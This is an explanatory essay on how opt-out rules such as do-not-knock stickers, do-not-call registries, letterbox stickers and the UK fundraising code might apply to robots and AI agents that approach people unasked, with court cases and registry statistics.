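# Opt-out rules for robots and AI agents that approach people

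## What does it mean to opt out of being approached?

An opt-out rule permits one party to contact another until the other refuses. Under existing rules of this kind, a householder can put up a no-soliciting sign, a telephone subscriber can add a number to a do-not-call list, and a web browser can signal with every page request that its user objects to tracking. These rules were developed for human salespeople, call centres and websites. Robots and AI agents now initiate contact too, mostly with people who never asked for it. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and can contact people without a human ordering each message.

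Suppose a woman walks past a robot outside a shop on a busy street, and the robot turns toward her, wishes her good afternoon and starts to describe a discount. She could have done very little beforehand to prevent this. The sign on her front door applies only to people who come to her home, and her entry in the do-not-call list covers only her telephone. She could have taken another street, or worn headphones, which may help. In the experiment described in *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot called out to passersby, and the researchers addressed groups as well as individuals because people on their own were usually busy with a phone or listening to music.

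The scene is only slightly ahead of what robots already do. On 3 December 2026, a humanoid robot named Futurist walked among the crowds on Fifth Avenue in New York. It posed for photos and tried to answer questions, according to Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*. Researchers have been testing robots that initiate contact with people for years. *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021) reports an experiment from the summer of 2019, in which a team placed a humanoid in the corridor of a large shopping mall to test whether it could make pedestrians stop and stay until it had delivered its message.

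### Approaching, passing and observing

An unsolicited approach is contact that one party begins, in person or by message, with a person who did not specifically ask for it. In *Key concepts for direct marketing using electronic mail*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a person who asks a company to email its summer brochure. The brochure is solicited, but a later email about a new offer is unsolicited because the person never requested that particular message.

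An approach also has to single somebody out. British rules define direct marketing as material "directed to particular individuals", and the ICO does not apply its email rules to banner adverts because they appear to anyone who visits the page. A robot that plays a jingle to everyone on the pavement is like a billboard, but it makes an approach if it turns to one walker. This is true even if the robot isn't selling anything, such as when a charity sends it out to collect signatures.

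Passing close to someone is different from approaching them, even when the machine talks. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes roughly knee-high delivery robots on crowded city streets. They repeatedly came close to collisions, people kept letting them pass, and almost nobody stopped to take an interest. A workable test is whether the robot would still have a job to do on an empty street. The delivery robot would, and would do it faster, but the robot outside the shop would not.

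A robot can be unwelcome even when it is only passing people. *Make Room for Robots*, a summer 2026 essay by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Chicago pedestrian who instinctively got out of the way of a delivery robot with its headlights on. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the city's programme. Moe and Andrews mostly discuss remedies that cities already use for bikes and food carts, such as permits, speed limits and weight caps. These rules apply to the robot no matter who is on the pavement, and it is hard to see how one pedestrian could opt out of being passed by robots.

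People who tolerate a passing robot have also not given it permission to start a conversation. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) asked 345 people in Germany and Japan whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city. Respondents saw a single picture of a cleaning robot and read a description of an encounter with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44. This attitude is called "existence acceptance", which means passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. An operator (the person or company that deploys a robot or agent and can be held to account for it) could not use these figures to defend a talking sales robot, because the survey measured acceptance of cleaning robots, not of robots that start conversations.

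Silent observation, as by a camera, does not demand anyone's attention. Any harm comes from the recording and what happens to it. The 2019 mall experiment shows that people can be offered a way to opt out of observation without one for refusing an approach in advance. A notice board told pedestrians that an experiment was under way, and anyone unwilling could have their video and sensor data removed, but the board offered no way to tell the robot beforehand not to try to stop them.

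### Why strangers may approach at all

Most societies let strangers speak to each other without permission, and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) has a theory of why. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies it to robots. Its example is a man who taps a woman on the shoulder at a street corner to ask for directions. He knows she has not agreed to the tap, but he reasonably believes she would if he could ask first, and the contact is minor and customary. Lawyers call this presumed consent. They also recognise apparent consent, where someone reasonably but wrongly believes the other person has agreed, as when shaking the hand of a business partner who dislikes touch. A person who knows of the dislike cannot rely on apparent consent.

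A person who refuses in advance to be approached gives strangers notice of the objection, so none of them can reasonably believe that a conversation would be welcome.

It is less clear whether the presumption covers robots, because it rests on custom and there is hardly any custom yet about machines that accost pedestrians. MassRobotics, which hosted a workshop of officials, companies and standards bodies in Boston in September 2025, describes public robots as working among people who "have not opted in" and puts the burden of adapting on the robot. Kristen Thomasen goes further in the 2020 law article *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space*, arguing that a robot's entry into public space should never take priority over people's access to that space and use of it. Neither position forbids robots from addressing people, but both make it harder to treat a robot's freedom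 to do so as the default.

An opposing argument is that adults can look after themselves. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used this argument in 2004 to reject one objection to human advertisers, that they catch people off guard. *Unzumutbare Belaestigungen* (Glöckner, 2024) reproduces the court's reasoning that an advertiser who addresses a mature consumer in public will not usually push that consumer into an unwanted contract, so this danger no longer makes the method unfair. The remaining objection is to the interruption itself. A single interruption is minor, so the strength of that objection depends largely on how many there are.

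### Four ways to refuse

A registry is a central list of people, numbers or addresses that approachers must not contact. A person signs up once, and every approacher must then compare its own contact list with the registry and remove the matches, a step known as scrubbing. This only works if the approacher has a list in advance, as a call centre does but a robot approaching passers-by on a pavement does not.

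A posted refusal is a sign or sticker at a place that tells anyone who comes not to approach. It requires no list and no knowledge of who lives there, but somebody must control the place. Thomasen defines public space as space where nobody has a property-based right to exclude others, so under that definition a pedestrian has nowhere to post a sign. The manager of a mall or private plaza can post one, but may well have invited the robot.

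A refusal signal is an automatically sent, machine-readable message that states a person's refusal. It travels with the person or the device, so it could in principle work on a street as well as on a website. It works only if a receiver can read it and an operator has reason to obey it.

An on-the-spot refusal turns away one particular caller or robot during the contact. It is the only one of the four that requires no preparation, but it comes too late to prevent the interruption. A robot may also fail to detect it. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a social robot in a church that speaks first when a social cue, such as a person's gaze, suggests that someone wants to talk. Some visitors kept looking at it and then walked off while it was still talking. A human canvasser would take that as a no, but software needs a rule to interpret it that way.

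Gaze is a doubtful sign that someone wants to be approached. In the street study reported in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by never noticed the robot, and most of those who did stared at it without slowing down. People look at robots because robots are odd, so a robot that treats a look as an invitation will tend to approach people who are curious but may not want to talk.

### Opt-out, prior consent and the people who never act

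The alternative to an opt-out is prior consent, or opt-in, which forbids contact until the person agrees to it. Someone who has agreed can normally withdraw that consent later, which is called revocation. One statute can contain both models. *Werbung per Telefon Mail Fax Brief* (2020), a guide from the Munich chamber of commerce (IHK München), explains that Germany's unfair competition act bans any advertising to a person who recognisably does not want it, and separately bans telephone advertising to consumers who have not agreed beforehand.

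The choice between opt-out and prior consent matters mainly because many people never state their wishes. If everyone did, the robot could approach the same people under either rule. But refusing takes a few minutes and saves only a few seconds of annoyance later, and many people never learn that they can refuse. Suppose 1,000 people use a street, 700 would rather no robot spoke to them, 300 would not mind, and one in ten of each group acts on their preference. Under an opt-out, 70 people refuse and the robot may approach the other 930, including 630 who would rather it didn't. Under prior consent, 30 people agree and the robot may approach only them, which excludes 270 others who would not have minded.

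These figures are invented, but the trade-off does not depend on them. The default applies to everyone who stays silent, so it determines whether the rule mostly leads to unwanted approaches or missed ones. Requiring prior consent looks better if an unwanted approach is worse than a missed one, or if most people dislike being approached. An opt-out rule looks better where many people would welcome the contact but could not have known to ask for it, such as a lost visitor who meets a robot that gives directions. In both cases, silence under an opt-out rule is weak evidence that a person is willing to be approached.

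### The five parts of a working regime

Whichever default it starts from, a regime for refusing approaches needs five parts:

1. A way to express refusal that an ordinary person can find and use.
2. A duty on approachers to look for refusals before they make contact.
3. A way to identify the approacher, so that a person can report who broke the rule.
4. A list of exemptions, which settles who may make contact in spite of a refusal.
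5. A penalty that reaches offenders, including those who hide or work from abroad.

A refusal has no force unless robots and AI agents have a duty to check for it. Opt-out rules also need exemptions, because some contact has to be allowed despite a refusal. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a police officer who orders a driver to wait at an accident scene over the driver's objection, which tort law excuses as "constructive" consent. A robot that shouts a warning about a falling beam to someone who has opted out would have a similar excuse.

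The British telephone rules have all five parts. Subscribers can list their numbers in the Telephone Preference Service, the national registry. Legal Guide's *Basis for Use*, an older copy of the regulator's guidance, tells companies to check the call lists they buy against the registry. Callers must say who they are and display their number, according to the ICO's *Electronic and telephone marketing*. Most of the rules exempt calls that the person has asked for. The regulator can fine an organisation that persistently ignores objections. The rules are already stricter for automated calls, which require the person's specific consent beforehand.

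### Why machines change the problem

An approach is profitable when the chance of a response, multiplied by the value of a response, exceeds the cost of the approach. Suppose a response is worth $50. A human canvasser who earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each passer-by costs $1 per approach, so at least one person in 50 has to respond to cover the cost. An AI agent that sends messages for a tenth of a cent each needs only one response in 50,000, and the annoyance of the other 49,999 people doesn't affect whether the sender continues. These costs are assumed for illustration, but AI agents were already sending strangers unsolicited emails in December 2025.

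Street robots are not yet cheap enough to approach people in large numbers. Futurist costs $89,000, and its maker has sold around a dozen of the full-sized machines. Over three years, at 300 days a year and six hours a day, that is about $16 an hour before repairs and supervision, which is close to a wage. Cheaper models exist, and running a robot for longer hours would lower the hourly cost. For now, though, a flood of approaches is a more pressing worry by email than on the street.

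Many machines can also run the same software, so if it misses a certain kind of refusal, all of them will miss it at once. The best reason for optimism about an opt-out is that one update could make a whole fleet respect a refusal, whereas a sales company would have to retrain its staff one by one.

When someone refuses a robot's approach, the person responsible for the robot may not hear it. A human canvasser who is told no is also the person who has to stop, but a robot's operator may be somewhere else, or close by and unrecognisable. For *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), two hidden researchers steered trash-barrel robots around plazas in New York while the public assumed that the machines moved by themselves. In the *Too good to be true* experiment, the man at the controls sat a few metres away with his back to the people the robot was addressing, and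 looked like a student studying. If a pedestrian says "leave me alone" to such a robot, the refusal has no effect beyond that moment unless the robot records it, the operator receives it, and the operator's other robots get it too.

MassRobotics recommends registering robots and making them identifiable, and Moe and Andrews recommend a public register of authorised deployments. Either would help a pedestrian find out whose robot it was. Unlike a do-not-call registry, though, these registers would list robots and their operators rather than the people who have opted out.

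## Do signs and stickers keep solicitors away?

The law presumes that occupiers tolerate ordinary callers, so a seller who walks up a garden path and knocks is not trespassing. This permission, called an implied licence, covers the walk to the door, the knock and a short wait. People are similarly presumed to consent to a stranger asking them for directions. The occupier can withdraw the licence at any time, either by asking a particular caller to leave or by putting up a sign at the gate that applies to all callers. A seller who reads the sign and still goes to the door is trespassing.

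Few householders would sue over a knock, because a court would award them very little. Some American towns therefore make it an offence to ignore a no-soliciting sign. Under the City of Monroe's *Compliance with anti-solicitation signage*, a legible notice near the entrance with words such as "No Peddlers" is "a good and sufficient legal warning", and a seller who wilfully enters anyway commits a violation and a public nuisance. The householder then only has to phone to report the seller. In the Powell Tribune's *Death of a salesman ordinance*, the police chief of Powell, Wyoming, told residents that officers could come and cite a seller who ignored a sign.

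A town can also make solicitation opt-out by treating the absence of a sign as consent. Under one American municipal code, an occupant who has posted no sign counts as having consented to solicitors from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. during daylight saving time and from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. the rest of the year.

### Permits, bans and lists in American towns

Many towns also license sellers. In Utah, Roosevelt City's *Solicitation Ordinance* requires applicants to supply a criminal history report no more than 180 days old. In Massachusetts, the Town of Foxborough's *Do Not Solicit Registry* requires solicitors to register with the town and carry a licence from the police. A permit does not help a resident who wants no callers at all, but it lets the town identify a seller who is the subject of a complaint and revoke the seller's permit.

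In November 1931 the town of Green River, Wyoming, declared uninvited selling at private homes a nuisance and attached criminal penalties. Other towns copied the rule, and such laws are still called Green River ordinances. They require sellers to get consent before visiting, instead of requiring residents to opt out. At least one town requires signs on its main roads reading "Green River Ordinance Enforced", which in effect serve as a no-soliciting sign for every home. Wyoming's supreme court upheld the original ordinance in 1936, although free-speech rulings limit how far a town can go.

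Do-not-knock lists are a milder measure, borrowed from the telephone. Bloomfield Township's *Know Who's Knocking* (2025) describes how one works in a Michigan suburb:

1. A resident or business owner adds an address to the township's registry.
2. A seller obtains a permit from the township and keeps it visible while working.
3. Every day, the seller downloads the current list and must not go to the addresses on it.
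4. A resident who has trouble with a seller notes the details of the licence and complains to the township clerk.

Political and religious callers may still visit households on the list, and so may township residents who solicit within half a mile of their own home.

Registrations take effect at different speeds. The City of Claremont's *Do Not Knock Registry*, in California, updates live. Some townships elsewhere update their lists monthly, and others only once a year, on 1 July. A household that signs up for a yearly list in August can wait almost eleven months. One township charges households $25 a year to be listed.

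The written penalties look serious. The Town of Pembroke's *Do Not Knock Registry*, in New York State, lists a fine of at least $500, up to 15 days in jail, or both, plus loss of the permit. Clarkstown, also in New York, set a maximum fine of $2,500 in 2016. Its supervisor told Mid-Hudson News that several hundred people had contacted the town to register within two days (*Rockland County town establishes do not knock registry*, 2016).

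Sign-ups show that people want such a list, but not that sellers obey it. Testing that would take data on how often sellers knocked at addresses before and after they were listed, or at least how many citations the town issued. Citations would still be a poor measure, because a low number could mean either that sellers comply or that residents don't report violations. So it's unclear whether American do-not-knock lists work.

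### Australia's sticker goes to court

Australia has a better record of enforcement, because its national consumer regulator took companies to court. The Consumer Action Law Centre, an advocacy group, created the sticker after consumers complained that door-to-door salespeople had misled and pressured them, according to its *Landmark Federal Court decision a ringing endorsement*. Australian law already required sellers to leave when asked, with a maximum penalty at the time of A$50,000 per breach. It was less clear whether a sticker counted as asking, since the occupier had not yet spoken to anyone.

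The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), first tested this against Neighbourhood Energy, an electricity retailer in Victoria, and its marketing contractor. Salespeople had failed to leave the homes of two consumers who had put up notices, according to SmartCompany. In September 2012 the companies agreed to pay A$1 million, including A$850,000 from the retailer. The ACCC's *$1 million in penalties for door-to-door sales* describes multiple breaches, so the total overstates the penalty for ignoring a sticker. Because the companies consented to the orders, the case did little to test the opposite view.

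The energy company AGL disputed the legal force of the signs. In November 2011, a salesperson for its South Australian business knocked on a door and tried to negotiate an energy contract. The door had a sign with a crossed-out knocking fist and text that told callers not to knock and made clear that uninvited sellers were unwelcome. While AGL was fighting the case, it was also mailing hundreds of thousands of do-not-knock stickers to its own customers with their bills, as Mumbrella reported in *AGL launches 'do not knock' sticker campaign*. A customer with a sticker on the door is harder for a rival company to win over, so a firm with many existing customers can gain from stickers that turn away all sellers, even if it would like its own salespeople to ignore them.

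In 2013, a court ruled against AGL, finding that a "do not knock" sign is a request to leave, according to the ACCC's *Court confirms salespeople must not ignore 'do not knock' signs*. A seller who sees the sign and knocks has therefore already disobeyed that request. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Court imposes penalties for ignoring 'do not knock' sign* (2013) reports that a separate order later imposed penalties of A$35,000 on the AGL company and A$25,000 on CPM, its marketing firm.

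The A$60,000 penalty was large for one knock, but it came two years after the event and required a regulator willing to litigate over a single visit. In May 2013, the same court had ordered AGL companies to pay A$1.555 million and CPM to pay A$200,000 for other illegal selling practices, including false statements to consumers, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's account of the ruling. The penalty for ignoring the sign added less than 4% to that total. Consumer Action Law Centre had also heard that some industries were ignoring the sticker or claiming that it did not apply to them. The rulings make that claim much harder to defend, but they don't show how often sellers comply.

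### Britain's zones and the three-step rule

British councils sometimes use one sign to cover a whole neighbourhood. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising describes these "no cold calling zones" as protection against bogus callers and distraction burglaries, in which a caller occupies the resident while a theft takes place. Guidance from the Chartered Trading Standards Institute recommends them only for small areas, such as a cul-de-sac, where there is a real local need and residents overwhelmingly support the zone. Requiring that support makes sense, because a zone also turns away callers whom some residents might have welcomed.

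The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, bars charity fundraisers from collecting at a home with a "no cold-callers" sign or in a no-cold-calling zone. They also must not leave donation bags at a home with a "no charity bags" sign.

The code also bars street fundraisers from approaching people who are sitting down, standing in a queue or clearly working. On streets and council-run sites, they must keep three metres away from places where people have to stop or squeeze past, including cash machines, pedestrian crossings and the entrances to shops and stations. They may work only from 9am to 7pm, or 10am to 7pm on Sundays and public holidays.

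Under the "three step" rule, a fundraiser who has approached somebody may take no more than three steps alongside them. If the person has not stopped by then, the fundraiser must stop trying to talk to them and must not follow. If the person does stop, the code separately requires the fundraiser to end the conversation when asked.

This rule is clever because a passer-by can refuse by continuing to walk, without speaking or being rude, and the fundraiser doesn't have to interpret a facial expression. At a normal walking pace, the encounter lasts about two seconds. The rule is also almost precise enough to program, unlike an instruction to be considerate. The church robot that kept talking while visitors walked away had no such rule.

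However, the code is not legally binding. The regulator investigates complaints, usually publishes its findings, and can ask a registered charity to stop displaying its Fundraising Badge. These measures matter mainly to charities with a reputation to protect. Councils have firmer powers through street collection permits, whose conditions take priority over the code. Mondaq's *Community interest company committed breaches of Code of Fundraising Practice, regulator finds* lists typical permit conditions, including that collectors must remain stationary, which rules out even the three steps.

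### What letterbox stickers show

Leaflets through the letterbox are easier to study than knocks on the door, because people can count the stickers refusing leaflets and weigh the leaflets. Several places have also switched from letting residents opt out to requiring their prior consent, so the two defaults can be compared. An unaddressed leaflet is not quite an approach, because it singles nobody out, but a sticker on a letterbox works like a sign on a door.

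Dutch households have been able to refuse leaflets since 1993 under a code run by the advertising industry. A "nee/nee" sticker refuses both leaflets and free local newspapers, and a "nee/ja" sticker refuses only the leaflets. Amsterdam reversed the rule on 1 January 2018, so distributors may deliver leaflets only to letterboxes with a "ja/ja" sticker. Trade associations challenged the change and lost in three courts, including the Supreme Court. *Verkenning landelijke invoering opt-in systeem voor ongeadresseerd reclamedrukwerk* (Vaendel and Hubers, 2024), a study for the Dutch government, reports that 22% of municipalities in a 2022 survey had made the same switch.

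*A default nudge in waste management* (Endendijk and Botzen, 2023) examines Amsterdam's switch to an opt-in rule for leaflets. Under the old rule, 55% of households had no sticker and received everything, according to VU Amsterdam's summary of the study, *Changing letterbox stickers from YES to NO reduces paper waste in Amsterdam* (2023). Under the new rule, 15% asked for leaflets. *Banning Unsolicited Store Flyers*, a 2025 article in Marketing Science, covers seven Dutch municipalities that switched between 2018 and 2020, where the share of households receiving leaflets fell from about 75% to 37.5%.

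France has tried both systems as well. Its opt-out sticker, "Stop Pub", dates from 2004. From 2022 to 2025, 14 areas with about 2.7 million inhabitants tested an opt-in system, in which advertisers could deliver only to households with a "Oui Pub" sticker. According to the official evaluation, the *Rapport d'évaluation de l'expérimentation « Oui Pub »* (2024) by the French government's sustainable development office (CGDD), about 17% of households used the Stop Pub sticker in 2020. Use of the Oui Pub sticker ranged from 0.33% to 18.42% across the test areas, and the figure adjusted for population and housing was about 7%.

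Subtracting both the refusers and the accepters leaves the households that got whatever the default gave them:

| Place | Source | Refused under opt-out | Accepted under opt-in | Left to the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | VU Amsterdam | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Seven Dutch municipalities | *Banning Unsolicited Store Flyers* | about 25% | 37.5% | about 37.5% |
| France | CGDD | about 17% | about 7% | about 76% |

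The French row is rough because it compares a national figure with one from the trial areas. The Connexion's *'Opt in' letterbox advertising trial scrapped* reports that around a third of French homes now use Stop Pub, and using that figure would lower the last column to about 60%. Even so, the default determined the outcome for a very large group in all three places.

A fair number of households without a sticker would apparently have refused advertising if refusing had taken no effort. In the French survey, 42% of people said they received too much advertising, but only about 17% had put up the sticker, and one in ten of those without one did not know where to get it. The Dutch shopping data support this, because most households that stopped receiving leaflets had not been relying on them. *Banning Unsolicited Store Flyers* compared about 900 households in the seven municipalities with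 similar households in places that had kept the opt-out, using nine measures such as total spending and the number of shopping trips. The households that stopped receiving leaflets hardly changed their behaviour, except that the share of their purchases on promotion fell by less than one percentage point.

However, only 51% of people in the French trial areas knew whether their own commune was taking part, so some who wanted leaflets probably never learned that they had to ask for them. Dutch advertisers similarly complain that municipalities have little reason to publicise a sticker that brings in more waste paper.

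The figures on paper waste are less conclusive than those on take-up. VU Amsterdam attributes a 5–10% reduction in the city's paper waste to the switch, worth €135,000 to €285,000 a year in collection and recycling costs. In the French trial areas, collected paper waste fell by 48% on average. But leaflet use was already falling sharply. In France it dropped from about 900,000 tonnes in 2019 to about 400,000 in 2023, and Vaendel and Hubers found waste paper falling in Dutch municipalities with and without the new sticker. The Connexion concluded that the French trial areas had followed the national trend. The CGDD found a markedly steeper fall in the trial areas than nationally and thought it very likely that the trial had contributed, though it could not tell by how much. The CGDD's evaluation is the better authority on its own data, but most of the 48% may still have other causes.

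French leaflet distributors complied better when households had to opt in than when they had to opt out. Among households with a Stop Pub ("no advertising") sticker, 57% reported that some leaflets kept coming. The Oui Pub trial allowed leaflets only in letterboxes with a "yes" sticker. The trial areas set up test letterboxes and found that distributors largely obeyed, apart from a few lapses by small local businesses. Supervision may explain part of the difference, as the two biggest distributors had helped to prepare the trial and knew that officials were checking. The default also matters, because a delivery worker who overlooks a "no" sticker delivers an unwanted leaflet, while one who overlooks a "yes" sticker delivers nothing. Some trial areas reported that no leaflets arrived at all, even in letterboxes with a "yes" sticker.

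Amsterdam still needed penalties to enforce its sticker rule. Residents reported about 2,000 wrong deliveries in a year, according to the Dutch trade publication RetailTrends, and the city announced fines of €500 per leaflet. RetailTrends also reported that seven distributors had repeatedly delivered to the wrong homes, and that the city later ordered them to pay that amount if they did it again. Some other senders tried to avoid the rule by addressing leaflets "to the residents of" a street and number. They regarded these as addressed mail, but a Rotterdam court ruled in November 2023 that the sticker rule covered them too.

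France went back to the opt-out on 1 May 2025, although 63% of residents in the trial areas favoured extending Oui Pub. *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser le dispositif « Oui Pub »* (Dezarnaud, Grelier and colleagues, 2025), a bill from members of several parties, would make the scheme national.

### What a person in the street lacks

Sellers can see a sign on the door as they decide whether to knock. The Powell police chief's only advice on placement was that sellers must be able to see the sign as they go to knock. A do-not-solicit list has to reach sellers earlier, and it reaches only those who deal with the town. Someone selling without a permit would never have downloaded the list but could still read a sticker. The Town of Westlake, Texas, acknowledges in its *Register for the Do-Not Solicit List* (2023) that its list is "by no means going to prevent every solicitor". Claremont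 tells residents on its registry that they don't need a sign but may find one helpful, and sells them stickers for $3.

The householder also has to find out who ignored the sign. This is fairly easy with door-to-door selling, because a salesperson who wants a signature must eventually name the company. British street fundraisers must be identifiable by their clothing or stand, and any required badge must show a photograph and the charity's or employer's contact details. Leaflets are harder to trace, and Dutch advertisers argue that nobody can prove who put one in the wrong letterbox. But one company, Spotta, delivers about 96% of Dutch leaflets, and there are few complaints about its kind of leaflet bundle. Most complaints under the industry's code concern political parties and local businesses. Refusals seem to work best against large organisations that expect to be identified and have something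 to lose.

A pedestrian has nowhere to post a sign and no implied licence to withdraw, because the fundraiser is there with permission from the council or the site owner. A badge on a coat would be visible to fundraisers and robots as they approach, but neither trespass law nor the three-step rule gives it any force. Pedestrians have the right to keep walking, but this doesn't prevent the next approach, so someone who passes six fundraisers on the way to work has to refuse six times, and may have to do it again the next morning.

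## How does a do-not-call registry work, and did it reduce calls?

In the 1990s, Americans who disliked sales calls had to refuse them one company at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Telemarketing* reports that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 led to federal rules requiring every telemarketing company to keep its own do-not-call list, which a household joined by asking that company. The request lasted, unlike a refusal to a street fundraiser, but a household usually had to answer a call from each company before it could ask.

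In January 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, adopted a central registry so that one request would cover most sellers. It had spent three years reviewing its telemarketing rules and considered more than 64,000 public comments, most in favour. The registry opened on 27 June 2003. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*, people registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and almost 52 million by the end of September.

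Far more people signed up for the do-not-call registry than have used most opt-out stickers. Farbman (2005), in *Has the Do Not Call Registry Turned Out To Be a Survey*, cited estimates that 45% of all American landline numbers were on the list within about two years. A much smaller share of French households have a Stop Pub sticker. A ringing phone is a worse interruption than a leaflet, and people could sign up without having to find a sticker.

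### One number on the list

People can register a mobile number on the US do-not-call registry for free, either on its website or by calling a toll-free line from that phone. The FTC originally planned to remove numbers after five years, but Congress abolished the limit in February 2008, a few months before the first registrations would have expired. A number now stays on the list unless its owner deletes it, or the phone company disconnects it and someone else takes it over. The registry's contractor checks for reassigned numbers every month by comparing the names and addresses on the old and new accounts. People who switch phone companies but keep their number stay registered.

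To call people in Ohio, a company that sells replacement windows creates a profile on a separate website, gives its tax number and subscribes to the area codes it plans to call. The first five are free. Rijo (2026) reports in *Telemarketers face $85 per area code as FTC raises Do Not Call* that each further area code has cost $85 a year since 1 October 2026, up to $23,425 for the whole country. A seller that makes a million calls a year nationwide pays about 2.3 cents per call, so the fee gives it little reason to skip checking the registry.

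A company that hires a call centre must still hold its own subscription to the registry. Under the FTC's rules, the call centre cannot buy the list once and use it for all its clients. Every subscriber must also certify, under penalty of law, that it will use the numbers only to avoid calling them.

The file the company downloads contains ten-digit phone numbers and no names or addresses. The FTC updates it daily. After the first download, the company can take a shorter file of added and deleted numbers. The company then removes any registered numbers from its own call list. A business with only a few people to call can instead type in up to ten numbers at a time to see which are registered.

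Sellers must download the list again at least every 31 days. If the window company last downloaded it on 28 February, it may keep calling the woman in Ohio until the end of March. The delay was longer in 2003, when new registrations took three months to take effect, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017).

If a salesperson calls her in May anyway, she can complain to the FTC online or by phone. If the caller was a live person, the FTC first checks that her number is on the registry. It accepts complaints about robocalls from anyone, because a sales robocall is illegal without the person's written permission, whether or not the number is registered. Officials can look up complaints alongside records of which companies have downloaded the list, but those records don't show whether a company then removed the listed numbers from its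 call list.

Since August 2017 the FTC has also published a daily list of the numbers people complain about, with the date, time and topic of each call. Companies that make call-blocking software use the list to recognise abusive callers, so the woman's complaint can help block a caller even if nobody prosecutes.

### Who may still call

The registry covers calls that try to sell something. The woman in Ohio can still lawfully hear from:

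- charities, and companies that raise money for them, although a hired fundraiser must stop calling for a particular charity if she asks;
- political parties, candidates and campaigns, because the FTC's definition of telemarketing leaves them out;
- pollsters and survey companies, as long as they don't also try to sell her something;
- companies with purely factual news, such as an airline that has cancelled her flight;
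- companies she has recently dealt with;
- companies to which she has given signed permission.

Most sales calls to businesses are exempt too.

A company may call a customer on the national registry for 18 months after their last purchase, payment or delivery, and may call someone who made an inquiry for three months afterward. Someone who buys a mattress in January 2026 could get sales calls from the shop until July 2027. She can end the calls at any time by telling the shop to stop, even if she keeps buying things there. The older company-specific list is therefore still useful for stopping calls that the national one permits.

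The FTC acknowledges that many people regard calls from companies they have a "business relationship" with as violations. Some don't know that these calls are exempt, and others don't realise that one small purchase created such a relationship. The confusion is worse when the caller belongs to the same corporate group as the shop but uses a different name. Regulators then consider whether the customer would be surprised by the call and how similar the names and products are.

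Some sellers have deliberately stretched the exemptions. Several argued that a person who filled in a sweepstakes form had started a business relationship with them. The FTC has rejected these arguments, and since 2015 the seller has had to prove that the relationship exists. Other sellers bought phone numbers from lead generators, companies that collect the details of possible customers, without checking them against the registry. Some lead generators find those customers by cold-calling, so a single sales pitch can produce two or more illegal calls. A newer trick is to lure people to a website with a free prize or a job offer and get them to "agree" to calls from hundreds of companies.

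American figures don't show what share of unwanted calls comes from exempt callers. The FTC leaves political, charitable and debt-collection calls out of its published statistics on complaint topics because it considers them less likely to break the rules. There is some evidence that political calls were a nuisance. Caslon Analytics' *Do Not Call Registries*, an older overview of such schemes, mentions households that received more than 20 recorded political calls a day. Exempt organisations can download the list free and voluntarily avoid calling the people on it, but 709 organisations claimed exempt status to get it in fiscal 2025, very few for a country with so many charities and campaigns.

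### What the complaint figures count

The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) covers the five fiscal years to 30 September 2025:

| Fiscal year | Active registrations | Complaints | Organisations that accessed the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 244.3 million | 5.01 million | 12,107 |
| 2022 | 246.8 million | 3.05 million | 11,185 |
| 2023 | 249.5 million | 2.12 million | 10,347 |
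| 2024 | 253.7 million | 2.09 million | 9,418 |
| 2025 | 258.5 million | 2.62 million | 9,725 |

The FTC released these figures on 11 December 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). As of early December 2026, the FTC had not yet published an edition for fiscal 2026.

The first column counts phone numbers, and one person can register several. Numbers that a phone company has disconnected but not reassigned also stay on the list. New Hampshire has about 96 registrations for every 100 residents and Alaska has 57, but these rates don't measure the share of people who have refused sales calls.

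The figures in the last column fell by about 20% between 2021 and 2025. Perhaps fewer companies now sell by phone, or perhaps more of them don't check the registry, which would be worrying. We can't tell which from the table.

Complaints rose 26% in 2025 but were still 48% lower than in 2021. In its announcement, the FTC wrote that "unwanted calls" were about 48% lower, a stronger claim than the data support. The FTC does not verify complaints, and their number can change for reasons that have little to do with how many calls people receive.

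Complaints can fall even when calls don't, because complaining takes effort and people who think nothing will happen may stop reporting calls. Software also blocks many calls before the phone rings, and people rarely complain about those. All the major American phone companies now offer blocking or filtering to at least some customers, and the makers of Nomorobo, a call blocker, report that it has stopped nearly 4.1 billion calls. Blocking spares people interruptions, but the registry didn't cause that improvement. Other errors push complaint figures up. Some people complain about calls that an exemption allows, and as the registry grows, more people become eligible to complain about live callers.

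Estimates of call volume suggest that very few robocalls lead to a complaint. According to *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), from YouMail, a company that sells robocall protection, Americans received about 4.25 billion robocalls that month. The FTC received about 133,000 robocall complaints a month in fiscal 2025. If call volumes were similar in both periods, there was about one complaint for every 32,000 robocalls. Some of those calls were lawful, such as airline notices, but even if nine in ten were, only about one unlawful call in 3,200 led to a complaint. A slight change in people's willingness to complain could therefore hide a large change in the number of calls.

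The longer record also suggests that complaints depend on more than the registry. The FTC received about 63,000 robocall complaints a month in late 2009, more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017 and about 92,000 a month in fiscal 2024, before the rise to 133,000. The registry grew throughout this period, so its growth can't explain both the sixfold rise and the later fall.

### Did registered people get fewer calls?

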